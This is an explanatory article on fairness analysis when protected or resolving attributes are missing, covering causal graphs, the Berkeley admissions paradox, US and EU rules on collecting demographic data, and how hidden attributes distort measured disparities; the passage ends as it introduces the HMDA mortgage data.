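# Missing attributes and hidden confounders in fairness analysis

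## Protected, proxy and resolving attributes in a causal graph

Fairness analysis examines whether a decision-making system, such as an admissions committee, a lending rule or a machine-learning model, disadvantages some people because of characteristics like race or sex. An analyst usually starts with records of past decisions and compares how often different groups obtained the favourable result. Many such records do not include race or sex. Many also omit some of the factors the decisions were based on, so the analyst has to reason about causes that the data only partly describe.

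A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which decisions should not depend, according to the law or the analyst. Much of the theory connecting protected attributes to decisions developed around one case, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's 101 graduate departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) puts the admission rates at about 44.2% for men and 34.6% for women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the gap in a 1975 article in *Science*.

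Write A for the protected attribute, with A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men, and R for the decision, with R = 1 for admission. *Demographic parity* is the requirement that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(R = 1 | A = 1) = P(R = 1 | A = 0)

The bar means "among those with". Berkeley's figures violate the requirement, and the *risk difference* gives the size of the violation. It is the protected group's rate minus the comparison group's rate, here 34.6 − 44.2 = −9.6 percentage points. An analyst can also compute it within a *stratum*, a group of people who share the same values s of the attributes S that the analyst controls for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*, use that version:

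RD(s) = P(R = 1 | A = 1, S = s) − P(R = 1 | A = 0, S = s)

At Berkeley the natural stratum is the department, since each department made its own admissions decisions. The six largest departments had these figures:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
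| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | −15 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 15 points lower. This happened because about half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. *Simpson's paradox* is a trend that vanishes or reverses when the data are split into groups. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page that takes the table from a statistics textbook, recalculates the overall rates as if equal numbers of men and women had applied to each department. The men's rate becomes 39% and the women's 43%.

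Bickel and his co-authors found the same thing across the university. Women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, and admission rates within departments did not differ significantly between the sexes. They attributed the overall gap to social influences before the application, and concluded that the admissions committees were not to blame. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the causal relationships between the variables, which the table does not show.

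### Arrows, equations and interventions

A *causal graph* shows an analyst's assumptions about causes. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly causes the second. The arrows never form a loop. The usual graph for Berkeley has three nodes, sex (A), department (D) and decision (R), and three arrows: A → D, because men and women chose departments at different rates; D → R, because departments differed in how many applicants they admitted; and A → R, because the committees may have responded to sex itself.

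A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point forwards. Two such paths lead from sex to the decision. The single arrow A → R is the *direct effect*. The path A → D → R carries an *indirect effect* through department, which makes department a *mediator*, a variable on a causal path from the protected attribute to the decision.

Behind each node stands a *structural equation*, a rule that produces the variable's value from its direct causes plus a noise term for everything else. For Berkeley the equations are

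A = f(N₁), D = g(A, N₂), R = h(A, D, N₃)

and one reads them as instructions to carry out in order. N₂ might contain an applicant's interests and schooling, and N₃ the strength of the application. In the standard analysis the three noise terms are independent, which amounts to assuming that nothing outside the graph influenced both the choice of department and the decision.

A variable that does influence two others is a *common cause*, or *confounder*. It creates an association between them that neither produces. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct an example in which an automated system decides which teachers to fire, and critics suspect that it penalises teachers who were given weak classes. Half the schools are in high-income neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start the year at a high level. In low-income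 neighbourhoods 20% do. The system fires teachers at these rates:

| | Weak class | Strong class |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income neighbourhood | 1% | 2% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 25% | 6.75% |

Most weak classes are in low-income neighbourhoods, so the overall firing rate for their teachers is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. For teachers of strong classes, it is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75% = 5.8%. Demographic parity holds exactly, although in rich neighbourhoods teachers of weak classes are almost four times as likely to be fired as teachers of strong classes.

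An *intervention* exposes the problem. Intervening on a variable, written do(A = a), replaces its structural equation with a fixed value, which deletes every arrow pointing into it. If every teacher received a weak class, neighbourhood would no longer affect who had one. Half the teachers would face each of the two rates in the first column, giving an overall rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13%. If every teacher received a strong class, the figure would be about 4.4%. An intervention gives everybody the same value, whereas conditioning on that value, as in P(R | A = a), selects the people who happen to have it, along with whatever else they have in common.

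### Resolving and proxy attributes

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, sort the variables downstream of a protected attribute by whether their influence on a decision is acceptable. The protected attribute influences a *resolving attribute* in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Their example is department choice. A *proxy attribute* carries information about the protected attribute and, in the analyst's view, should not affect the decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of an applicant's postcode in university admissions, which depends on race because housing is segregated.

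A variable *blocks* a directed path if it lies between the path's two ends. A non-resolving variable exhibits **unresolved discrimination** if some directed path from the protected attribute to it is not blocked by a resolving variable. In the Berkeley example, if department is labelled as resolving, it blocks the path that runs through it, so the decision exhibits unresolved discrimination only if the direct arrow A → R exists.

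Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, since it treats every path from the protected attribute as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. If the analyst accepts no variable as resolving, there can be no directed path from sex to the decision. This requirement is a causal counterpart of demographic parity, but the two can differ because a common cause can make sex and the decision correlated without a directed path between them. The definition also requires the causal graph, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion computed from the joint distribution of the data can in general replace the definition.

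The benevolent viewpoint starts from the other end and permits every path except those that pass through a proxy. A predictor R exhibits no **proxy discrimination** based on a proxy Z if intervening on the proxy leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged, for all values z and z′:

P(R | do(Z = z)) = P(R | do(Z = z′))

The reason for defining this in terms of the proxy is partly practical. Nobody can assign race or sex at random, and it is hard to say what changing a person's race would involve, but an experimenter can alter a name or a postcode on a form.

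A small linear model shows how a predictor can meet the condition. Suppose that a feature X depends on both the protected attribute and the proxy, X = γA + βZ + N, and that the prediction is R = λZ + μX. Fixing the proxy at z gives

R = (λ + μβ)z + μ(γA + N)

The proxy's influence disappears when λ = −μβ, and the predictor becomes R = μ(X − βZ). This predictor uses the recorded proxy to subtract the proxy's contribution to X. Deleting the postcode column would make that subtraction impossible, but postcode would still influence X.

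A similar problem arises with unresolved discrimination when the protected attribute A is unavailable. If a resolving attribute E takes the proxy's place, then X = γA + βE + N and R = λE + μX. The objectionable part of the prediction is μγA, which a predictor with access to A can subtract while keeping everything that passes through E. Without A, the obvious remedy is to stop using X by setting μ to zero, but this also removes the influence that reached X through E, which the analyst had accepted.

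### Counterfactual fairness

Unresolved and proxy discrimination are properties of a graph or of a whole population. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, frame their criterion around the individual: a person's prediction should have been the same had they belonged to another group, with all that follows causally from the change. For a person with attributes X = x in group a, and for every prediction r and every other group a′,

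P(R[A←a] = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R[A←a′] = r | X = x, A = a)

Here R[A←a′] is the prediction that the structural equations produce with the protected attribute set to a′. For a woman who applied to department C, the calculation has three steps. *Abduction* uses her record to update the distribution of her noise terms, which represent the interests and abilities that her record omits. *Action* replaces her sex with "male". *Prediction* runs the equations again with the updated noise, and may change her department as well as the decision.

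Testing counterfactual fairness takes more than editing one column. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that, in the Berkeley case, flipping sex while holding department fixed measures only the direct effect, while letting department change as well captures the direct and indirect effects together. Nothing causes sex in the Berkeley graph, so switching all the women to men would reproduce the men's admission rate. Counterfactual fairness requires that this switch change no individual's chances, so the two groups' average rates would already have to be equal. Bhadane and colleagues point out that counterfactual fairness therefore implies demographic parity here, and the 9.6-point gap violates it however even-handed the committees were.

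For this reason Kusner and colleagues include a path-dependent version in their appendix, and several later authors have built on the idea. It goes back to a thought experiment by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, in which female candidates keep their department preferences and change only the sex on the application form. If there are no hidden confounders, the table above is enough to carry out the experiment for the six departments. Applying the men's admission rates to the departments that the women chose yields 30.3%, the same as the women's actual rate, so the average direct effect is almost exactly zero. But this average combines opposite effects in different departments. Compared with what the men's rates would have given them, women gained about 22 admissions in department A and about 12 in B, D and F together, and lost about 34 in C and E.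 Bhadane and colleagues warn that departments favouring different sexes can cancel out in this way, and they prefer a test of every department.

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not influence. Leaving out the protected attribute itself is not enough. In an insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to buy red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone overcharges that group. In a linear model, the insurer needs to use race as well as colour to separate the two reasons for buying a red car, so that its prices depend only on aggressiveness and it treats the races alike.

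### Deciding what counts as resolving

All these verdicts on Berkeley depend on how department choice is labelled. The committees look fair if it is a resolving attribute, but the same applications and decisions exhibit unresolved discrimination if it is not. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes the usual treatment as a labelling exercise, in which researchers mark the direct path as unfair and the path through department as fair before they calculate anything.

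One might hesitate over that label because department choice could itself be a channel for discrimination. Suppose a department had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised its programme in a way that put them off. Women would have applied elsewhere, and the table would look the same. More data could reveal such a history, but how much responsibility a university bears for preferences that schools and families formed earlier would remain a moral and legal question.

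Courts have accepted some mediators as justification for a disparity and rejected others. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, argued before the US Supreme Court in 1970, a company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. Education mediated the effect of race on employment, much as department mediated the effect of sex on admission. The court held that business necessity did not justify the requirement, which disproportionately affected minority groups because fewer of their members had diplomas. *Business necessity* is the legal idea closest to a resolving attribute, since it excuses a disparity that arises from something the decision-maker legitimately needs to consider.

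The choice of which variables count as business necessities also changes the measured disparity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) reports an experiment with four such choices, which were no variables, a set of confounders, a set of mediators, and both sets. For each choice, the researchers removed the causal influences that were not excused from the data and measured the remaining gap between groups. The gap was smallest when they excused nothing. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) considers a case with two confounders, only one of which is an acceptable basis for decisions. A single figure for the association that both create is then of little use, and the analyst has to split it between them.

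Wang and colleagues state that no ground truth exists for resolving or proxy attributes, so their software has users supply the labels from knowledge of the field. Their risk difference also depends on those labels, because the strata must include all the resolving attributes and none of the proxies. If Berkeley's analysts had stratified by a proxy, they would have explained away part of the discrimination they were looking for.

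### Two different absences

So far every column has been present in the data. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) treats missing group membership and unmeasured confounding as separate problems. It offers cryptographic protocols that let an auditor work with encrypted sensitive data when group membership is missing, and tools for measuring sensitivity to unmeasured confounding. The Berkeley data shows why the two problems need different treatment.

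Without the column for sex, the Berkeley admissions data still include 12,763 applicants, about 41% of whom were admitted, and the admission rate for each department. But we can't tell which applicants belong to which group, so the risk difference, which is one group's admission rate minus the other's, is unknown.

If the data instead include sex but not department, the analyst can calculate the risk difference, which is −9.6 points. Committees that marked women down could have produced this difference, but so could committees that ignored sex, and a larger sample would only make the estimate more precise. Department is now a *hidden attribute*, one that affects the decision but is absent from the data. It is also the attribute that the analyst would have accepted as resolving.

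A hidden confounder can distort a fairness analysis even when sex and department are both recorded. In the teacher example, an analyst without the neighbourhood column would see equal firing rates of 5.8% and find nothing wrong. The true effect of a weak class, 13% against 4.4%, would no longer be *identifiable*, meaning that the data and assumptions would not determine a single value for it. At Berkeley, the comparison within departments isolates the direct effect of sex only if no hidden confounder links department choice to admission. The statistician William Kruskal challenged this assumption in an exchange with Bickel.

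## Why protected and resolving attributes are missing from the data

The Berkeley records included every applicant's sex. Most American lenders don't have this information for credit card or car loan applicants, because federal law stops them from asking. European companies face a different restriction that has much the same effect on ethnicity data. Resolving attributes are often missing because nobody recorded them, or because whoever did will not share them.

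### What US lenders may ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. A federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), now applies the Act through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally lets lenders request any information in connection with a loan, but forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A form may offer titles such as "Ms" and "Mr" only if it tells applicants that choosing one is optional. The ban does not cover age, so a lender can usually compare approval rates by age but not by race.

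The rationale is that a loan officer who does not know an applicant's religion cannot hold it against them. But this leaves the lender no direct way to check its own decisions for discrimination. Regulation B makes an exception for *self-tests*, in which a lender asks the forbidden questions to monitor its compliance with the Act. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, and that the law forbids discrimination based on their answer or their refusal to answer.

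The rule is reversed for mortgages. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender that receives an application to buy or refinance the applicant's main home must ask for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If the applicant declines to answer, the lender notes their ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from their appearance or surname. Video applications are treated as in-person ones. If an applicant leaves the questions blank on a mailed form or an online form without video, the lender need not ask again. The resulting data mix applicants' answers with staff guesses, and some values are missing.

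Congress ordered a similar data collection for small firms in section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but no lender has yet had to comply. The CFPB issued a rule in 2023, lenders challenged it in three courts, and the CFPB postponed it more than once. The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) narrows the collection and moves the compliance date to 1 January 2028.

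| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | 100 or more covered loans in each of two consecutive years | 1,000 or more |
| Firms counted as small | Annual revenue up to $5 million | Up to $1 million |
| Merchant cash advances, farm loans and very small loans | Included | Excluded |
| Reasons for denial, and pricing | Reported | Not reported |

The Bureau defends the narrower rule as a way to get reliable data without disrupting lending. It points out that mortgage reporting also began in the 1970s with few lenders and few items, and grew over the following 50 years. Analysts will eventually have the race and sex of the owners of many firms that apply to large lenders, but these data will not show whether some owners pay higher interest than others or why a lender turned a firm down.

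The new rule also changes the demographic questions to follow a 2025 executive order that required agencies to remove questions about gender identity and record sex as male or female. As a result, analysts cannot use the form's data to compare groups by gender identity.

### The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B

Until July 2026, lenders that could not ask about race still had a reason under Regulation B to estimate how their policies affected different races. The Supreme Court established the doctrine of *disparate impact* in *Griggs*, the case about high school diplomas. The doctrine allows a challenge to a neutral policy that falls more heavily on a protected group and has no adequate justification. Regulation B had applied it to credit since 1977 as the "effects test". A policy with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful even if the effect was unintended, unless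 the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. To defend a policy, a lender needed to know how it affected each group and what the alternatives would have done.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test, effective 21 July 2026, and the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, reproduces the new official commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under that commentary, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

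The legal dispute is about the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and the other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this phrase does not refer to effects. Employment law, by contrast, covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied on the housing phrase when it recognised disparate impact in housing in 2015. The drafters of the 1977 regulation relied instead on the Act's legislative history, including a Senate report that allowed courts and agencies to consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide.

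Opponents reply that the court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact, and that Congress borrowed the phrase soon afterwards. The 2015 housing decision gives them some support, since it also recognised disparate impact under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about effects. The Bureau considers that part of the decision too thinly reasoned to guide the reading of a different law. The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact in credit. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to have the rule set aside. A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

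One of the Bureau's policy concerns was that the threat of disparate-impact claims may lead lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent. On this view, a lender that tests several scoring rules and picks the one with the smallest racial gap has let race influence its choice. Supporters of the effects test would say that the lender has looked for an equally good rule that does less harm. A less discriminatory alternative is hard to find without comparing the groups, so the two positions imply different views of whether the lender should have data on race and sex.

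Lenders still have some reasons to measure disparities under the new rule. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws that cover other credit. Because these laws still applied to lenders, several commenters who supported the change asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could still use *proxy analysis*, which estimates the demographic make-up of their applicants. Industry commenters also asked the Bureau to state that a statistical imbalance alone does not prove intentional discrimination, which suggests they expect plaintiffs to keep using disparities as evidence of intent.

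Lenders' incentive to estimate disparities has weakened most where the data were already poorest. Mortgage lenders must request race and sex, and they still face disparate-impact claims under federal housing law. A credit card company generally may not ask about either, and on the Bureau's reading an unintended disparity no longer violates the federal credit law. NCLC notes that the April rule did not change the limits on what lenders may ask. In states without their own disparate-impact laws, such a company has less to gain from estimating a disparity, and it might worry that a written estimate would help a plaintiff show that it knew. Other federal agencies have made similar changes. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had ended its own enforcement of disparate-impact claims.

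### Sensitive data in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing *special categories* of personal data, however they obtained them, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. These categories cover race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

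The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity but not sex or age, unless an exception applies. A European employer can therefore compare how a hiring tool treats men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. It still needs one if it guesses people's ethnicity from other data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.

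The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created a need for such data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring, to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, and to identify gaps in their data that prevent them from complying. A *provider* is roughly the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a *deployer* is one that uses it. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not give this permission to deployers or to providers of other AI systems.

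The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission, and deployers of those systems now have one too, as do providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system, and that tools outside the high-risk class can do similar damage. Their example was software that assesses applications for public permits, which could keep certain groups from obtaining a public service.

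Everyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect them.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
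- The organisation does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been sufficient.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had wanted a narrower extension. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" for every group of users, but its scope is still wide. Outside the high-risk providers, it covers any bias likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

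Some of these conditions make an audit harder. If the organisation is not allowed to give other parties access, an independent auditor probably could not work with the individual records under this permission. Deleting the data also makes it hard to check a year later whether the correction lasted. The permission for deployers and for lower-risk systems creates no duty to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know about it can choose not to collect the data.

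### Organisations that do not collect, people who do not answer

Companies often lack data on protected attributes even where the law lets them collect it. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on commercial machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. Many teams had no demographic information about individual users. Some could obtain only coarse figures, such as the demographics of a school or neighbourhood, and wanted methods for auditing their products with those. Much academic work on fairness at the time assumed that datasets recorded each person's group membership.

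For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus, Elena Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners in or close to algorithmic fairness to learn why these attributes are missing. Legal uncertainty was a common obstacle. Practitioners who wanted demographic data often had to persuade their company's lawyers and privacy staff, and the privacy staff had good reasons to collect as little as possible. Companies also worried about how customers or the press would react if they started asking about race. Some practitioners doubted that the answers would be accurate, or that a short list of categories could represent people fairly.

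Interviews like these show which obstacles people encounter, but not how common each one is across an industry. Practitioners who agree to talk about fairness probably work at companies that care more about it than most. If so, the studies understate how often data is missing because nobody has tried to obtain it.

People may also refuse to disclose these attributes. A loan applicant who suspects the lender of racial bias may leave the question about race blank, even if the lender promises that the answer will not count against them. Others skip a question because no category fits them, or because they do not see what their religion has to do with a loan. Some groups may refuse more often than others, which distorts even comparisons among the people who answer.

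### Why deleting the attribute does not make a model blind to it

*Fairness through unawareness* is the policy of leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs. A ban on asking about the attribute imposes this policy on lenders. Unawareness can stop a person from acting on the attribute, but a statistical model can learn to treat groups differently without receiving it.

Suppose a bank trains a model to reproduce the scores that its loan officers gave in the past. Let S be the applicant's financial record, and let A = 1 for members of the protected group. The officers deducted 10 points from everyone in that group, so the past scores were

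Y = αS − 10A + N

where N is noise. The bank deletes A from the data but keeps Z, which equals 1 for people who live in a particular district. Half of the applicants live there, and 70% of them belong to the protected group, compared with 20% of applicants from elsewhere. To keep the arithmetic simple, let S be unrelated to both A and Z.

The officers' deduction averaged 7 points in the district and 2 points outside it. The linear model that fits the old scores best is therefore

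R = αS − 2 − 5Z

It has turned the penalty for group membership into a 5-point penalty for living in the district. About 78% of the protected group live there, but only 27% of the comparison group, so the protected group's scores are still about 2.5 points lower on average. Residents from the comparison group, whom the officers never penalised, now lose points too.

With only one proxy, a quarter of the original gap remains. Real applications contain many more clues to group membership. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of a set of yes-or-no features is true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other, with the features otherwise unrelated. Guessing someone's group from one feature is right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of nine features raises this to 73%, 25 features to 85%, and 101 features to 98%. At that point a flexible model could restore most of the 10-point gap,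 although no single feature looks like a proxy.

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had built an experimental tool to rate job applicants, trained on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Engineers corrected how the tool treated those terms, but they could not be sure that it would not penalise other terms in the same way, and the company eventually abandoned the project. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

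Regulation B permits questions whose answers give information about characteristics a lender may not ask about directly. For example, a lender may ask about immigration status but not national origin. In many cases it may not ask about marital status, but the CFPB's official commentary on § 1002.5 acknowledges that questions about alimony or child support can reveal it, and allows them because the answers are relevant to the applicant's finances. Banning all such questions would leave lenders with little information for judging a loan.

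The bank in the example also cannot see the 2.5-point gap, because it deleted the column that would have shown it. Without that column, it cannot correct the model either, just as the insurer in the red-car example could not correct its prices without knowing race. Nobody at the bank chose the district as a stand-in for the protected group. Because the 2026 commentary to Regulation B requires intention, the officers' original deductions would break the Act, but the model that learned from them might not.

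### Why resolving attributes are missing

The gaps in records of decisions come from how organisations make those decisions and what they are willing to disclose. No law prevents a university from recording why it rejected someone, or a lender from recording everything its staff considered.

| Cause | Example | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | A borrower's explanation for a missed payment | Whoever heard it, if they remember |
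| Someone judged it in person | An interviewer's impression of a candidate | The interviewer |
| The holder withholds it from outsiders | Credit scores, which US mortgage data omit from the public version | The lender and the regulator |
| It is a trade secret | The inputs and weights of a commercial risk score | The vendor |
| Nobody can measure it directly | Academic ability | Nobody |

Organisations keep records for their own purposes, which rarely include a later study of discrimination. Regulation B requires a written application for a loan on the applicant's main home, but a lender can meet this requirement by writing down the spoken information that it normally considers, so a fact that mattered in one unusual case may go unrecorded. Its absence makes little difference if such cases are rare and spread evenly, but an analyst who has never seen the information cannot check whether they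 are.

Decisions made in person pose a further problem because the judgement may depend on the protected attribute. Suppose an interviewer scores candidates for confidence and marks women lower than men for the same behaviour. If the company keeps the scores, an analyst may treat confidence as a resolving attribute and conclude that the final decisions were fair, even though the scoring was discriminatory. If the company does not keep them, the analyst cannot distinguish this company from one whose interviewers observed a real difference. To tell the two apart, the analyst would need evidence of what the candidates did, such as a recording that other people could score without knowing who was speaking.

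Outsiders see less than the organisation does, and often less than its regulator. In its small-business rule, the CFPB acknowledges that the data it will collect omit some legitimate credit-risk factors. It plans to warn users that the data alone generally cannot show whether a lender complied with the law. Its own examiners obtain more information from a lender before reaching a conclusion. Journalists and academics have no such power, and may not receive everything that lenders report, because the Bureau is still reconsidering what to publish and what to delete or alter for privacy. It intends to propose rules on this after the first year of collection, so outsiders are unlikely to see data on individual applications before 2029.

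This arrangement also affects how much weight to give a lender's defence. When an outside study finds a racial gap, the lender can reply that the study omitted a relevant factor. That may well be true, but the lender could supply the missing factor and has chosen not to. Customers' privacy is a legitimate reason not to publish their files, but a weaker reason for refusing to let a trusted third party analyse them under supervision.

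Trade secrecy can keep information even from the person a decision affects. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, with warnings about their limitations. Loomis could check the answers that he and his records had supplied, but the developer treated the method as proprietary and did not disclose how the tool weighed them. An auditor who had every input that a defendant can see might still not know which of them affected the score.

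The last cause in the table would remain even if every organisation opened its files. Universities want to admit able students and lenders want borrowers who will repay, but neither ability nor reliability appears in a database. What appears is a test score or a repayment history. A simple model of a test score is

T = Q + P + N

where Q is ability, P is the effect of preparation and N is luck on the day. If one group had better schools or more coaching, P will differ between the groups even among people of equal ability. An analyst who accepts ability as a resolving attribute, and controls for T because Q is unavailable, has accepted the difference in preparation along with it.

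## How a missing resolving attribute changes a measured disparity

How much of a measured disparity a missing attribute could explain depends on how strongly the attribute affected the decisions and how much more common it was in one group than in the other.

### The formula for one hidden attribute

Suppose that within a single stratum, where everyone has the same recorded attributes, the decisions also depended on a hidden attribute that each person either has or lacks. Having it raises the chance of acceptance by d. A share p₁ of the protected group and a share p₀ of the comparison group have it. Among people who lack it, the decision-maker accepts a share b of the comparison group and b + t of the protected group. If the hidden attribute is a resolving one, t is the disparity the analyst is looking for, because it is the difference in acceptance rates between members of the two groups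 who are alike in every legitimate respect.

The acceptance rates in the stratum are

P(R = 1 | A = 1, S = s) = b + t + d × p₁

P(R = 1 | A = 0, S = s) = b + d × p₀

Subtracting the second from the first, and writing m for p₁ − p₀, gives the risk difference that the analyst measures:

RD(s) = t + d × m

The last term is the distortion. It is zero if the attribute had no effect on decisions or if both groups have it equally often. Because it is the product of two fractions, it is also smaller than either one. For example, an attribute that raises acceptance by 20 points and is 30 points rarer in the protected group produces a gap of only 6 points.

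The difference m matters only within the stratum. Suppose an analyst has data on everyone's income but not their savings. If people with the same income have similar savings regardless of group, the missing savings data does not distort the measured disparity, even if one group has far more savings overall. If several hidden attributes have additive effects, each contributes its own product, and a positive product can cancel a negative one.

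The attribute can help one group more than the other. The formula still works if d is the attribute's effect in the comparison group and t is the average gap between the groups among people with the same value of the attribute, weighted by how common each value is in the protected group. An analyst could equally well use the protected group's d and the comparison group's weights, but would usually get a somewhat different t. Economists call this calculation the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

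### Fifty men and fifty women

Wang and colleagues introduce their visualisation software with the example of an invented university that receives applications from 50 men and 50 women. Each applicant has a low or high test score and chooses either computer science or electrical engineering.

| Test score | Major | Men applying | Women applying | Admission rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
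| Low | Computer science | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| Low | Electrical engineering | 20 | 10 | 40% |
| High | Computer science | 5 | 15 | 60% |
| High | Electrical engineering | 15 | 5 | 80% |

The university treats men and women identically, so t is zero in every row. It admits 25 of the men and 21 of the women, a gap of 8 points, because more women chose the harder major.

Without the column for major, an analyst can compare men and women only within each score group. Among applicants with low scores, the university admits 10 of 30 men and 8 of 30 women, a risk difference of −6.7 points. Among those with high scores, it admits 15 of 20 men and 13 of 20 women, a difference of −10 points. The formula gives the same figures. Choosing engineering raises the chance of admission by 20 points at either score. In the low-score group, one third of the women and two thirds of the men chose it, so m is −1/3,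 and multiplying by 20 points gives −6.7. In the high-score group, the shares are one quarter and three quarters, so m is −1/2 and the product is −10 points.

Controlling for the test score does not narrow the gap here, because each sex has 30 low scorers and 20 high scorers. An analyst could truthfully report that women fare worse than men with the same scores, and a reader might well take that for discrimination.

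The same distortion can conceal discrimination. Suppose the men and women trade places, so that most of the women apply to engineering and most of the men to computer science. With equal treatment, the university would admit 25 women and 21 men. If the engineering department instead rejects four women it would have accepted had they been men, two with low scores and two with high scores, the university admits 8 of 30 low scorers and 13 of 20 high scorers from each sex. An analyst without the column for major would calculate every risk difference as zero and miss that engineering accepted 30% of low-scoring women against 40% of low-scoring men, and 67% of high-scoring women against 80% of high-scoring men.

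### The Boston Fed fills in the missing columns

American mortgage lending provides an unusual example of how a measured disparity changes when missing attributes are added. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires lenders to report their mortgage business to the government, and since 1990 the reports have included each applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. The 1990 data showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders replied that the data lacked credit histories, debts and other facts they relied on.

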